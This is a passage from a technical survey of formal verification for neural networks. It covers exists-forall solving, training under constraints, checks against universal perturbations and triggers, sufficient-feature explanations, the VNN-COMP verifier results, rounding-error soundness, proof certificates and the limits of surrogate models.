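*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) avoids giving the solver a quantified formula. It adds two simple functions to the network that compute a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the last hidden layer, and it clips the unit's value to these limits. The solver can then ignore the earlier layers, however large they are, and search for a counterexample consisting of an input x and last-hidden-layer values z, within the limits for x, that make the output violate the property.

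When the search finds such a pair, the program makes the smallest change to the output weights that satisfies the rule at the stored values z. In the example with h₁ and h₂, suppose the limits are 0 and 1 and the weights are again w₁ = w₂ = 1. The counterexample z = (1, 1) adds the requirement w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1, and the smallest change gives w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The output is now always 0.5, although the rule allows 1. The method's advantage is that the new requirement is a single linear inequality, but this requirement can restrict the network more than necessary.

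The program makes one such correction after every ordinary training step and keeps correcting at the end of training until it finds no more counterexamples. Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that this final phase always ends, but it did for every model in their experiments. For linear rules, storing only the most recent counterexample was enough. In the worst cases on their synthetic tasks, a network trained on data corrected to obey the rules still broke them for more than half of the test inputs. The SMLE networks never broke the rules, but they were slightly less accurate and needed about twice the computation per prediction.

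Some rules, such as "a higher risk factor never lowers the risk score", compare two inputs, so the universal quantifier covers pairs of inputs. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, report that the earlier training procedure failed completely on such rules. In their new version, a counterexample adds a penalty to the training loss, and the penalty grows until the violation disappears. The final phase must still prove that no counterexample remains. If it runs out of time, the optimisation program can still give an upper limit on the size of any violation.

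Either way, a successful proof covers only the inputs in X. DeepSaDe can set the limits of X to the lowest and highest values in the training data. The guarantee would then not cover a later applicant whose income is higher than anyone's in the data.

### Attacks that work on every input

An attacker may look for one disturbance that misleads a classifier on many inputs. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as a small change δ that moves a sufficiently large set of inputs to a class t of the attacker's choice. If it has to work on every input in a set A, the question is

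∃δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, ∀x ∈ A: class(x + δ) = t

A trigger is similar, but it overwrites part of the input, for example with a small patch in the corner of an image. Here the defender hopes the answer is "no".

If A is a finite list, the formula needs one copy of the network per input, all sharing the same δ, and one existential query then decides the question. Francobaldi and colleagues describe the same construction, called a product network, as the usual basis for verifying rules about several inputs.

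Requiring the same δ for every input can make an attack impossible even when each input can be attacked separately. Suppose a classifier accepts an input x if the example network gives f(x) ≥ 5, which holds for x from about 5.83 to 8.17. An attacker wants it to reject both 6 and 8 by shifting them by the same δ, with |δ| ≤ 1. Neither input is locally robust, because a shift of −0.5 makes the classifier reject 6 and a shift of 0.5 makes it reject 8. But rejecting 6 requires a shift below about −0.17 and rejecting 8 requires one above about 0.17, so no single shift works for both. A verifier that checked the inputs separately could not prove that the attack is impossible.

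If no δ works as an attack on every input in a finite list, then none works on every input in a set containing that list. The search can therefore rule out attacks on an infinite set A by collecting inputs from A on which candidate values of δ fail, until no δ works for all the collected inputs.

An ordinary robustness check on one input can sometimes rule out every universal attack. In the example, any permitted shift keeps 7 between 6 and 8, and the classifier accepts that whole interval, so no universal attack exists if A contains 7.

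But real attackers do not need to succeed on every input. A more useful guarantee limits the share of inputs on which any single δ can mislead the model. The formula needs a true-or-false variable for each input to record whether the attack succeeds, and a condition on how many of these variables are true. For the inputs 6, 7 and 8, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" when asked for a shift that misleads the model on at least two of them, so no permitted shift succeeds on more than a third.

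For larger data sets, the number of copies becomes a problem. Wurm describes a method by Pham and Sun that combines random samples with bound propagation to give a statistical guarantee that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate. For example, a trigger that works on 90% of inputs works on all of ten randomly chosen inputs with a probability of about 35%. If such a trigger existed, the probability that a verifier could rule out a trigger that works on the whole group, for each of ten such groups, would be only about 1.4%.

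As Wurm notes, the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of the trigger question applies to this method too, so the method probably has to search over triggers in some cases. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows about 5 × 10²¹ triggers.

A proof also covers only the kind of attack that the formula describes. Wurm reports that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. This does not contradict a proof that rules out small patches, because a backdoor can respond to a signal other than a small patch.

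### Features that fix a prediction

Suppose a network refuses a loan, and the applicant wants to know which facts decided the matter. One possible answer is a small set S of features that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that the network would give the same answer whatever values the other features took. For an input v and a maximum size k, the question is

∃S, |S| ≤ k, ∀x: if x agrees with v on S, then class(x) = class(v)

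The existential variables are true-or-false choices, one for each feature, and the universal variables are the feature values.

A simple method starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches for an input that agrees with v on the remaining features but belongs to another class. If it finds one, the method puts the feature back. With n features, this takes n verification calls and gives a minimal set, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, though a smaller set may still exist.

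For example, a classifier might have three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and answer "yes" if 2a + b + c ≥ 2. If the input is a = b = c = 1 and the method removes a first, {b, c} is still sufficient because b + c = 2. The method then can't remove b or c, so it stops with two features, even though {a} alone is also sufficient.

Counterexamples narrow the search for the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the solver finds that a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 gives "no". This input differs from v only in a and b, so every sufficient set must contain a or b. If the search then tries {b}, the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 shows that the set must also contain a or c. The smallest set that meets both requirements is {a}, and the next solver call shows that it is sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used this method in 2019 to explain small neural networks.

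Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux proved in 2020 that deciding whether a sufficient set of size k exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with true-or-false features. The problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess the set and check it with a single verification query. A short reduction shows why it is also hard. Start from any question "is there a u such that for all v, ψ(u, v) is true?", where u consists of n true-or-false variables. Replace each variable uᵢ with two features, tᵢ and fᵢ, and keep the variables in v as features. The input to explain has the value 1 everywhere. The classifier follows three rules in this order:

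1. If some pair tᵢ, fᵢ is 0 and 0, the answer is "no".
2. If some pair is 1 and 1, the answer is "yes".
3. Otherwise, the answer is "yes" exactly if ψ is true with uᵢ = tᵢ.

The prediction for the input is "yes". If a set contains neither feature of some pair, both can become 0 and the prediction changes to "no". A sufficient set of n features must therefore contain exactly one feature from each pair. Choosing tᵢ makes uᵢ true, and choosing fᵢ makes it false. The other feature of each pair can become 0, so by the third rule the set is sufficient if and only if ψ holds for all v. A ReLU network can compute these rules, so finding the smallest explanation is as hard as the original question.

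For larger networks, tools therefore usually compute minimal explanations instead of smallest ones. VeriX (2023), a tool by Wu, Wu and Barrett, removes pixels from an image in this way and uses Marabou for the checks. A 28-by-28-pixel image needs up to 784 checks. VeriX lets the removed pixels vary only within a chosen distance of their original values, so the explanation is sufficient only for images close to the original. Without this limit, the guarantee would have to cover images that look like random noise, and an explanation could include most of the picture.

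### What one counterexample costs

The cost of a lemma depends on what remains unknown in the condition after the search has fixed the universal variables at the counterexample.

| Existential variables | Universal variables | What one counterexample adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knobs of a stable configuration | perturbed knobs and inputs | an excluded region, without the network |
| Coefficients of a Lyapunov function of fixed form | states | two linear inequalities |
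| All the weights of a neural Lyapunov function | states | a training example with a penalty |
| Output weights under a linear rule (SMLE) | inputs and last-layer values | linear inequalities |
| A universal perturbation or trigger | inputs | a copy of the network |
| A set of features | feature values | one clause, without the network |

Wurm classifies questions about weights as harder than questions about input perturbations, but a single lemma about output weights can be easier than one about perturbations. Once a counterexample fixes the values in the last hidden layer, each output weight is multiplied only by a known number, so the requirement is linear. Even after a counterexample fixes the input, a perturbation still has to pass through every ReLU unit, so the solver needs another encoding of all those units.

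In a search for a small explanation, 100 counterexamples add only 100 clauses, and each verification call still uses a single copy of the network. But a clause may rule out few feature sets, and the number of clauses can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the search can take a long time.

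## Specialised verifiers, rounding errors and checkable proofs

Suppose the solver has answered "yes" for p = 7 and an engineer builds the device with that setting. The device will behave as required if five premises hold:

1. The solver's answer is correct.
2. The formula matches the program that runs.
3. The model matches the real system.
4. The stability region covers the disturbances that occur in use.
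5. The condition expresses what the designer cares about.

The first two concern only software and arithmetic, and can fail even if the model is perfect. The second matters most when the network itself runs in the product, as in a collision-avoidance system. In the Intel applications, the network only stands in for a circuit during design, so nobody deploys it.

SMT solvers such as Z3 avoid rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, which makes them slow. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and the product of two such numbers can have 48. After six layers of weights, an exact value can need 168 binary digits or more. Brauße and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between exact solvers and specialised verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which can handle much larger networks but mostly use floating-point arithmetic.

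### Bounding outputs and splitting cases

A specialised verifier decides the universal part of an exists-forall query. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and must either prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find a counterexample. It starts by calculating bounds on the output.

For p = 7 and a radius of 0.5, the perturbed value p′ lies between 6.5 and 7.5. The first hidden unit of the example network, R(p′ − 1.5), therefore lies between 5 and 6, the second between 4.5 and 5.5, and so on. A verifier that combines only these intervals allows one unit to be at its highest value while another is at its lowest, so it bounds the output between −40 and 52, which is too wide to verify a threshold of 5.

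A better verifier stores each unit's value as an expression in p′. In this region every unit is either always active or always inactive, so the output is a single linear expression. The p′ terms cancel, leaving 6, so the verifier proves the condition without splitting cases.

Splits become necessary when a unit can be either active or inactive within the region. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with the network R(x) + R(y − x), where x and y lie between 0 and 1. It computes the larger of x and y, so its output never exceeds 1. The second unit's input, z = y − x, ranges from −1 to 1, and over that range R(z) lies between the lines z/2 and (z + 1)/2. The upper line gives an output bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, so the verifier splits on the second unit. The output is then x + (y − x) = y if y ≥ x and x otherwise,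 and is at most 1 in both cases.

Some tools split the input space by halving the range of one input at a time. Hjort and Rezine show that on this network, such tools can keep halving the range of x forever while the bound stays slightly above 1. Their own method cuts the input space along the line y = x instead. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than an older tool that cuts one input at a time.

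α,β-CROWN, whose development is led from the University of Illinois, also improves the bounds between splits. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below R(z) and can serve as the lower bound. To prove that the output above is never less than y, the best slope is 1, because x + (y − x) − y = 0. To prove that it is never less than x, the best slope is 0. With a slope of ½, the verifier could only show in either case that the difference is at least −0.5. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as a training program adjusts weights. The β part of the method brings the constraints from earlier splits, such as y ≥ x, into the same calculation. Graphics processors can then bound many cases at once.

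Like its predecessor Reluplex, Marabou remains closer to an SMT solver. The verifier NeuralSAT bounds outputs but also learns new constraints from conflicts, as an SMT solver's Boolean engine does.

### The scale of current verifiers

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs such tools on a common set of queries. In 2025, seven ranked tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, 2,575 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Marabou was not among the ranked tools in either year.

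The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026. The time limits are averages per query.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
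| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to check one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks. The ACAS Xu row shows that three tools now settle all 186 queries within the time limit.

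The overall share of 94% depends on which queries people submit. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that tries one kind of attack and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 46%. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 queries on a benchmark that the benchmark's proposer had selected for difficulty.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 queries involve small changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, so most units stay in one state. A stability region, by contrast, may cover 10% of each knob's value and the whole range of every input. The controller benchmarks are closer to this because they have few inputs, each with a wide range, and cersyve covers every state of the system. Three tools solved all 12 cersyve queries. In a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove anything, but they solved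 all 80 queries. The Intel networks described earlier had 21 ReLU units, so specialised verifiers could probably check stable configurations of much larger models.

### A verifier inside the exists-forall loop

GearSATδ's counterexample search is already in the form that these verifiers accept. The candidate is fixed, its stability region is a box, each input adds one more side to the box, and the condition is on the output. The verifier returns either a counterexample for the next lemma or a proof that the candidate is stable.

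The search for a candidate fits the competition's format less well because of the lemmas. Each lemma requires at least one knob to lie outside an interval, and all the lemmas must hold. The format takes a list of alternatives, each combining several conditions. With two knobs, each lemma can be met in four ways, so rewriting ten lemmas as such a list can produce about a million combinations. One could instead add a few ReLU units per lemma to compute the distance from p to the counterexample, and require each distance to exceed r + δ, but the network would then grow with every lemma.

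A simpler approach is to let an SMT solver or a Bayesian optimiser propose candidates and use the specialised verifier only to check them. A "yes" answer then depends only on that check, but a "no" answer still requires a complete search for candidates.

This would help with networks too large for exact arithmetic. It would not have made the Intel experiments much faster, because the completed solver calls took little of the time once an optimiser proposed the candidates.

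VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's specification language, removes some practical obstacles. It adds linear constraints between several variables, so a designer can require the errors of two wires to be similar. It also adds support for several copies of one network, which is useful for loops that add a copy for each counterexample.

No published experiment appears to use a specialised verifier to search for stable knob settings, but loops that call a verifier already exist for related problems. VeriX calls Marabou to find small explanations, and the full version of cersyve uses verifier-guided training to repair a safety certificate when a check fails.

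### The order of addition

A computer rounds the result of almost every floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 has one binary digit too many and can be rounded to 2⁵³, so the final result is 0. If the program subtracts first, the result is 1.

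The example network also adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and the device runs at p′ = 7.32, which is in the stability region of p = 7. The exact output is 6. The five active units contribute

116.4 − 212.8 + 96.4 + 13.92 − 7.92,

which the computer stores as 116, 213, 96.4, 13.9 and 7.92. If it works from left to right, it gets −97, −0.6, 13.3 and finally 5.38. If it first adds the two positive numbers 116 and 96.4, it rounds their sum to 212. Subtracting 213 then gives −1, and the last two terms bring the output to 4.98.

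With a threshold of 5, the same network passes with one order of addition and fails with the other, although the proof in exact arithmetic is correct. Real computers keep about 7 or 16 decimal digits, so their rounding errors are much smaller. But designers rarely control the order of addition, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and software libraries rearrange sums for speed.

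### Verified networks that fail in use

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can defeat a verifier in practice. They tested MIPVerify on image classifiers. MIPVerify should be exact in theory, but it relies on a floating-point optimisation program. They looked for images that MIPVerify only just certified as robust, then found permitted variations of these images that the running network assigned to a different class. Different implementations of the same network had different errors, so each needed its own search. They could also mislead a second verifier, CROWN, by choosing the network's structure and weights themselves.

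Szász and colleagues distinguished two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They added to a digit classifier a small component that changes its answers depending on the number format or the order of addition. The classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In some versions, changing only the number of images processed at once switched the behaviour.

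They tested eight verification methods, some in several configurations. All of them missed the version that reacts to the number format and the hardest version that reacts to the order of addition. That hardest version could still misbehave, but it never did in the eight environments they tried. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the harmful behaviour does not occur when the network is computed exactly.

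How much rounding errors matter depends on who made the network. Someone who trains their own network has little reason to expect it to contain a component built to exploit rounding, and ordinary rounding errors matter only if the output is very close to the threshold. A company that accepts a supplier's network because a verifier has approved it is at greater risk, since the supplier could have built in such a component.

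### Allowing for rounding errors

One remedy is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, it would store 116.4 as the interval from 116 to 117 and treat the other terms the same way. Working from left to right, it would get an output interval from 5.38 to 7.48. That interval contains the exact output, 6, but not the 4.98 that the program produces in the other order. If the verifier also uses the other order, its interval runs from 4.98 to 8.08 and the check correctly fails.

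Szász and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Outward rounding covers the deployed program if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations, but may not if the order is unknown or varies. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, takes rounding into account, but its developers claim this only for ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

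With a safety margin, a designer doesn't need to know the order in which the program adds numbers. The rounding error of a sum has a limit that holds for every order and grows with the number of terms and their absolute values. For the example network around p = 7, the absolute values add up to at most 464, and in 32-bit arithmetic the error is at most about 0.0002. A designer who proves an output of at least 5.001 can therefore be sure that the running program stays above 5. The same calculation would expose a component that relies on huge numbers cancelling out, because it would require a very large margin. In deep networks, however, each layer can magnify the errors of the one before, so the calculated margin may be much larger than any error that occurs.

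The third option is to run and verify a quantised network, whose weights and intermediate values are whole numbers or have a fixed number of decimal places. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order if no sum exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practical soundness. The designer has to verify the quantised network itself, since rounding the weights changes the function the network computes.

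Such networks can be hard to verify. One competition benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved the property in any of the other nine.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can also have bugs, like any other program. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 results list 955 wrong answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. PyRAT and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Agate's developer attributes its result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

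A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but the result can be ambiguous near the threshold. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the condition on one machine but not on another. They published one set of results without any tolerance and another that accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of a violation. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, because the additional counterexamples contradicted other tools' answers that the property held. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, whose answers of this kind are based on samples and are not claimed to be proofs.

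A tolerance changes the question, because a condition can hold exactly but fail once it is relaxed. A tool that proves the exact condition and a tool that finds a counterexample within the tolerance may therefore both be right. Since 2026, a counterexample that violates the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

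False proofs are harder to detect. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claim that a condition holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the benchmark on vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 conditions hold and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have found better bounds, or some of its 200 answers may be wrong.

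Two other benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much like the reduction that proves NP-hardness. Four tools solved all 100 of its queries, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks rarely find. Its proposers know these counterexamples exist, so they are likely to catch a tool that wrongly claims a proof. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered eight of SoundnessBench's 60 queries wrongly, and α,β-CROWN answered one wrongly. Vibecheck made no mistakes but left seven unanswered.

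In an exists-forall search, a false proof makes the procedure return an unstable configuration, while a false counterexample can make it wrongly answer "no". A false counterexample can also arise when a Bayesian optimiser evaluates the network in floating point and finds an output just below the threshold. Recalculating that output with exact fractions takes little time and shows whether the counterexample is real.

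### Proofs that a small program can check

To show that a particular answer is right, a verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Benchmarks cannot show this, though they can reveal that a verifier is unreliable.

For ReLU networks, a certificate can list the case splits and give a short argument for each case. Consider again the network that computes the larger of x and y, and the claim that its output o never exceeds 1. In the case y ≥ x, the constraints include

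o = x + h, h = y − x and y ≤ 1.

Adding them gives o ≤ 1, which rules out a counterexample with o > 1. The case y < x works the same way, with h = 0 and x ≤ 1. Such an argument always exists. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1.

Finding the splits and the multipliers is the hard part, and the verifier can use floating-point arithmetic for it. The checker only confirms that the splits cover all cases and that the sums are correct. It does no searching, so it can use exact fractions. If rounding has made a multiplier slightly wrong, the sum will not produce a contradiction and the checker will reject the proof, so the verifier has to correct the multiplier first.

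The storage and checking time a proof needs depend mainly on the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and about three linear constraints per unit in each case, so a proof with 10,000 cases can contain around nine million multipliers. The verifier has to store them all and the checker has to process them. Methods that are fast because they bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor would also have to record a justification for every bound.

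Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition and cite three papers on generating them, the earliest from 2022. The case for such proofs became stronger in 2026 with Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It solved 3,108 queries without a recorded error. If a small checker can confirm each proof that such a program produces, nobody needs to trust or read the program's code.

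A certificate supports the first premise but not the second, because it concerns only the formula. If the tool that translates the network into a formula parses the file incorrectly, the certificate proves a fact about a different network. This is a realistic danger because the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so every tool had its own parser and they accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and shared parsers. The certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed program, and dealing with that still requires a margin or a quantised network.

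For a "yes" to an exists-forall query, the certificate proves the universal half, that the stability region contains no counterexample. The existential half needs no certificate because anyone can check that the configuration satisfies η. A checker that builds the formula itself also protects the designer from errors elsewhere in the search, such as the one in the 2022 pseudocode.

A "no" needs more evidence, because the checker has to evaluate the network at every counterexample to confirm the lemmas and also needs a certificate that no candidate satisfies all the lemmas. For the Intel search that ended in "no" after 2,056 counterexamples, this would mean 2,056 evaluations of a small network and one certificate.

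## When a verified model says something about the real system

A proof that the example network's output stays above a threshold around p = 7 applies only to the network. It supports conclusions about a device if the network matches the device, the stability region covers the disturbances the device will meet, and the threshold reflects what the designer wants.

Whether a property proved for a network also holds for the real system depends partly on how people use the network. Intel's networks are surrogate models, which stand in for a circuit during design, so any difference between the network and the circuit weakens the result. When the network is itself the deployed controller or classifier, the solver checks what is actually deployed, apart from rounding errors. The main uncertainty is then how the surroundings respond to the network's outputs.

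### From the network's output to the device's

Let s(p, x) be the device's real output and f(p, x) the network's prediction. Suppose that, throughout the stability region and for all legal inputs, the network overestimates the output by at most e:

f(p′, x) − s(p′, x) ≤ e

If the solver has proved f(p′, x) ≥ T for the same points, then s(p′, x) ≥ f(p′, x) − e ≥ T − e. With a radius of 0.5, p = 7 guarantees an output of at least 6 from the network, so if e is 0.4, the device delivers at least 5.6. A designer who needs at least 5 from the device has to prove at least 5.4 for the network. The guarantee still holds if the network underestimates the device's output or is wrong outside the region.

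Engineers usually know only the average error on test data, which does not bound e. Suppose the device behaves exactly like the example network except between 7.2 and 7.3, where a resonance cuts its output to 0. The average error over the range from 0 to 10 is 0.06, but e is 6 around p = 7, so the guaranteed output is 0. A test at 100 random settings has a 37% chance of missing the drop.

Getting a bound from measurements also requires a limit on how fast the error can change between them. If the error changes by at most K per unit of p, and the measurements are h apart, then e is at most the largest measured overestimate plus Kh/2. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses this kind of argument to extend a check on a grid of states to all the states in between. If K = 20 in the region around p = 7, taking 101 measurements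 spaced 0.01 apart would add 0.1 to the bound on e. With five knobs, the same spacing would take about 10 billion measurements. K also has to come from knowledge of the device, since no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden drop between two of them.

Engineers can also choose the permitted error first. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers networks that replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers design the original controller to tolerate errors up to a chosen size, and a network that stays within this limit keeps the safety guarantee. Bounding the network's error is easier than bounding the error of a surrogate for a circuit, because the original controller is a program that engineers can run on any input.

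### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A configuration can have a high predicted output because the device performs well there or because the network overestimates the output. A search for the highest prediction favours both kinds of configuration.

Suppose a designer compares 100 regions in which the device's output is always 5. The network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its predictions are correct on average, but the highest of the 100 is typically about 6, so a designer who picks that region expects about 6 and gets 5. Comparing more regions widens this gap, because the highest of 10,000 predictions is typically about 6.5.

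Requiring stability removes some of these mistakes. The spike at p = 2 could come from a single faulty measurement in the training data, and with a radius of 0.5 the solver rejects it whether it is real or not. But an overestimate across a whole stability region still passes. Such broad errors are most likely where there is little training data. Brauße and colleagues note that few training points usually lie close to the stable configuration the solver finds, so the model is probably inaccurate there.

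### Measuring, retraining and solving again

SMLP therefore includes a refinement loop. Once the solver has found a stable configuration, engineers measure the real system at points in the configuration's stability region. They add the results to the training data, optionally with extra weight, then retrain the model and run the solver again. The model only has to be accurate where the answer depends on it.

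Suppose the device's plateau is actually 4.5 high. With a threshold of 5 and a radius of 0.5, the solver first returns p = 7. Measurements around 7 give 4.5, and a network retrained on them should predict about 4.5 there. The next search must then return a point elsewhere or "no".

Engineers can also use the loop to look for faults. If the solver finds a counterexample on the model, they try it on the system. If the system also fails, the fault is real, however inaccurate the model is. If the system passes, they use the measurements to improve the model. Brauße and colleagues look for stable counterexamples, where the failure persists at nearby settings, because these are easier to reproduce on the system.

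If the model has no counterexample, the system may still have one. The SMLP manual suggests making the condition stricter, for example by changing y ≥ 3 to y ≥ 3.01, or reducing the radius within which the failure must persist. Either change can reveal points where the model only just passes, which are good places to measure the system. By the T − e argument, if the model overestimates by at most e, every real failure of y ≥ 3 violates y ≥ 3 + e on the model, so raising the threshold by 0.01 allows only for overestimates of up to 0.01.

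Passing measurements do not prove that the whole region is safe. Twenty random measurements between 6.5 and 7.5 have a 12% chance of missing the drop between 7.2 and 7.3, and fifty have a 0.5% chance. Testing only this region is much better than testing across the whole range, but fifty measurements would still miss a drop one tenth as wide about 60% of the time.

The loop can also overlook the best configuration. It takes measurements where the model predicts a good result, so it may never measure a configuration whose result the model underestimates. Retraining can create new overestimates elsewhere, so the loop is not guaranteed to end quickly. Brauße and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SMLP had suggested safe and optimised configurations for a number of real devices at Intel, but they gave no figures on how often a proven threshold held on the hardware.

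### Checking a model against known physics

Engineers often know rules that the real system obeys, and a solver can check whether a model obeys them too. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free face, such as a riverbank. The training data came from 7,291 sites, 42% of which had moved in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The models used each site's groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and strength of shaking.

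An earlier model trained on these data was about 84% accurate, but in some areas it predicted less risk when the shaking was stronger. Kumar checked four rules:

- **A:** If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model does not predict spreading.
- **B:** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C:** More than 2.5 kilometres from a free face, with peak acceleration below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading.
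- **D:** Rule C holds at least where the slope is below 0.1%.

Kumar used Z3 to search for violations across the full range of all four features. The models were decision-tree ensembles and explainable boosting machines, which sum a curve for each feature and terms for pairs of features. Some versions had monotone constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

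| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Tree ensemble, three features monotone | 69.3% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Boosting machine | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Boosting machine, shaking monotone | 70.5% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Boosting machine, all features monotone | 67.2% | fails | holds | holds | holds |

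Monotone constraints guarantee rule B, but they control only the direction of an effect, so they cannot ensure that the prediction is below a given level at 5 metres. The last model narrowly fails rule A, giving one site a 50.3% probability of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of the violations. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained tree ensemble on a grid of 1.6 billion points, which took about three minutes, and found no violation of rule C. Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay between grid points, in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a free face.

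Rule B is harder to check because it compares two inputs, so the formula needs two copies of the model. This check took 480 seconds for the constrained tree ensemble. But the ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so it obeys the rule if every tree does. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. If one tree had failed, the result would have been inconclusive, because the other trees might have offset its violation.

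The constraints reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points in both families. Among 33 model variants, none with accuracy above 80% fully passed a sampled test of rule B. The rule may still be right, because the four features leave out much about the soil, and an unconstrained model may use the strength of shaking as a clue to what is missing.

A model that always predicts "no spreading" would satisfy all four rules and be right at 58% of the sites. The rules can therefore expose a faulty model but cannot show that a model is good. Kumar also stresses that the guarantee applies to the model rather than to the ground, and only within the chosen ranges. The thresholds in rules A and C are specific to Christchurch. Only four sites in the data meet the conditions of rule C, so the data provide little evidence about the situations it covers.

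### From a checked controller to a safe vehicle

When a network controls a vehicle, each output changes the next input. The properties that Katz and colleagues proved for the ACAS Xu networks concern one output at a time. A network could satisfy all of these properties and still cause a collision through a series of decisions.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that separates the proof about the physics from the proof about the network. Engineers first describe the vehicle's motion with differential equations and define a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a vehicle whose controller stays within the envelope never collides, however long it runs. This proof uses an invariant, a set of safe states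 that the vehicle cannot leave while it follows the envelope.

A simplified cruise control shows how the two proofs fit together. A car is d metres behind another and approaching it at v metres per second. The brakes reduce v by 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs v²/10 metres before it stops closing in. The invariant is d > v²/10. The controller decides once per second whether to brake or coast. Braking is always permitted, while coasting for a second uses up v metres and is permitted only if

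d − v > v²/10.

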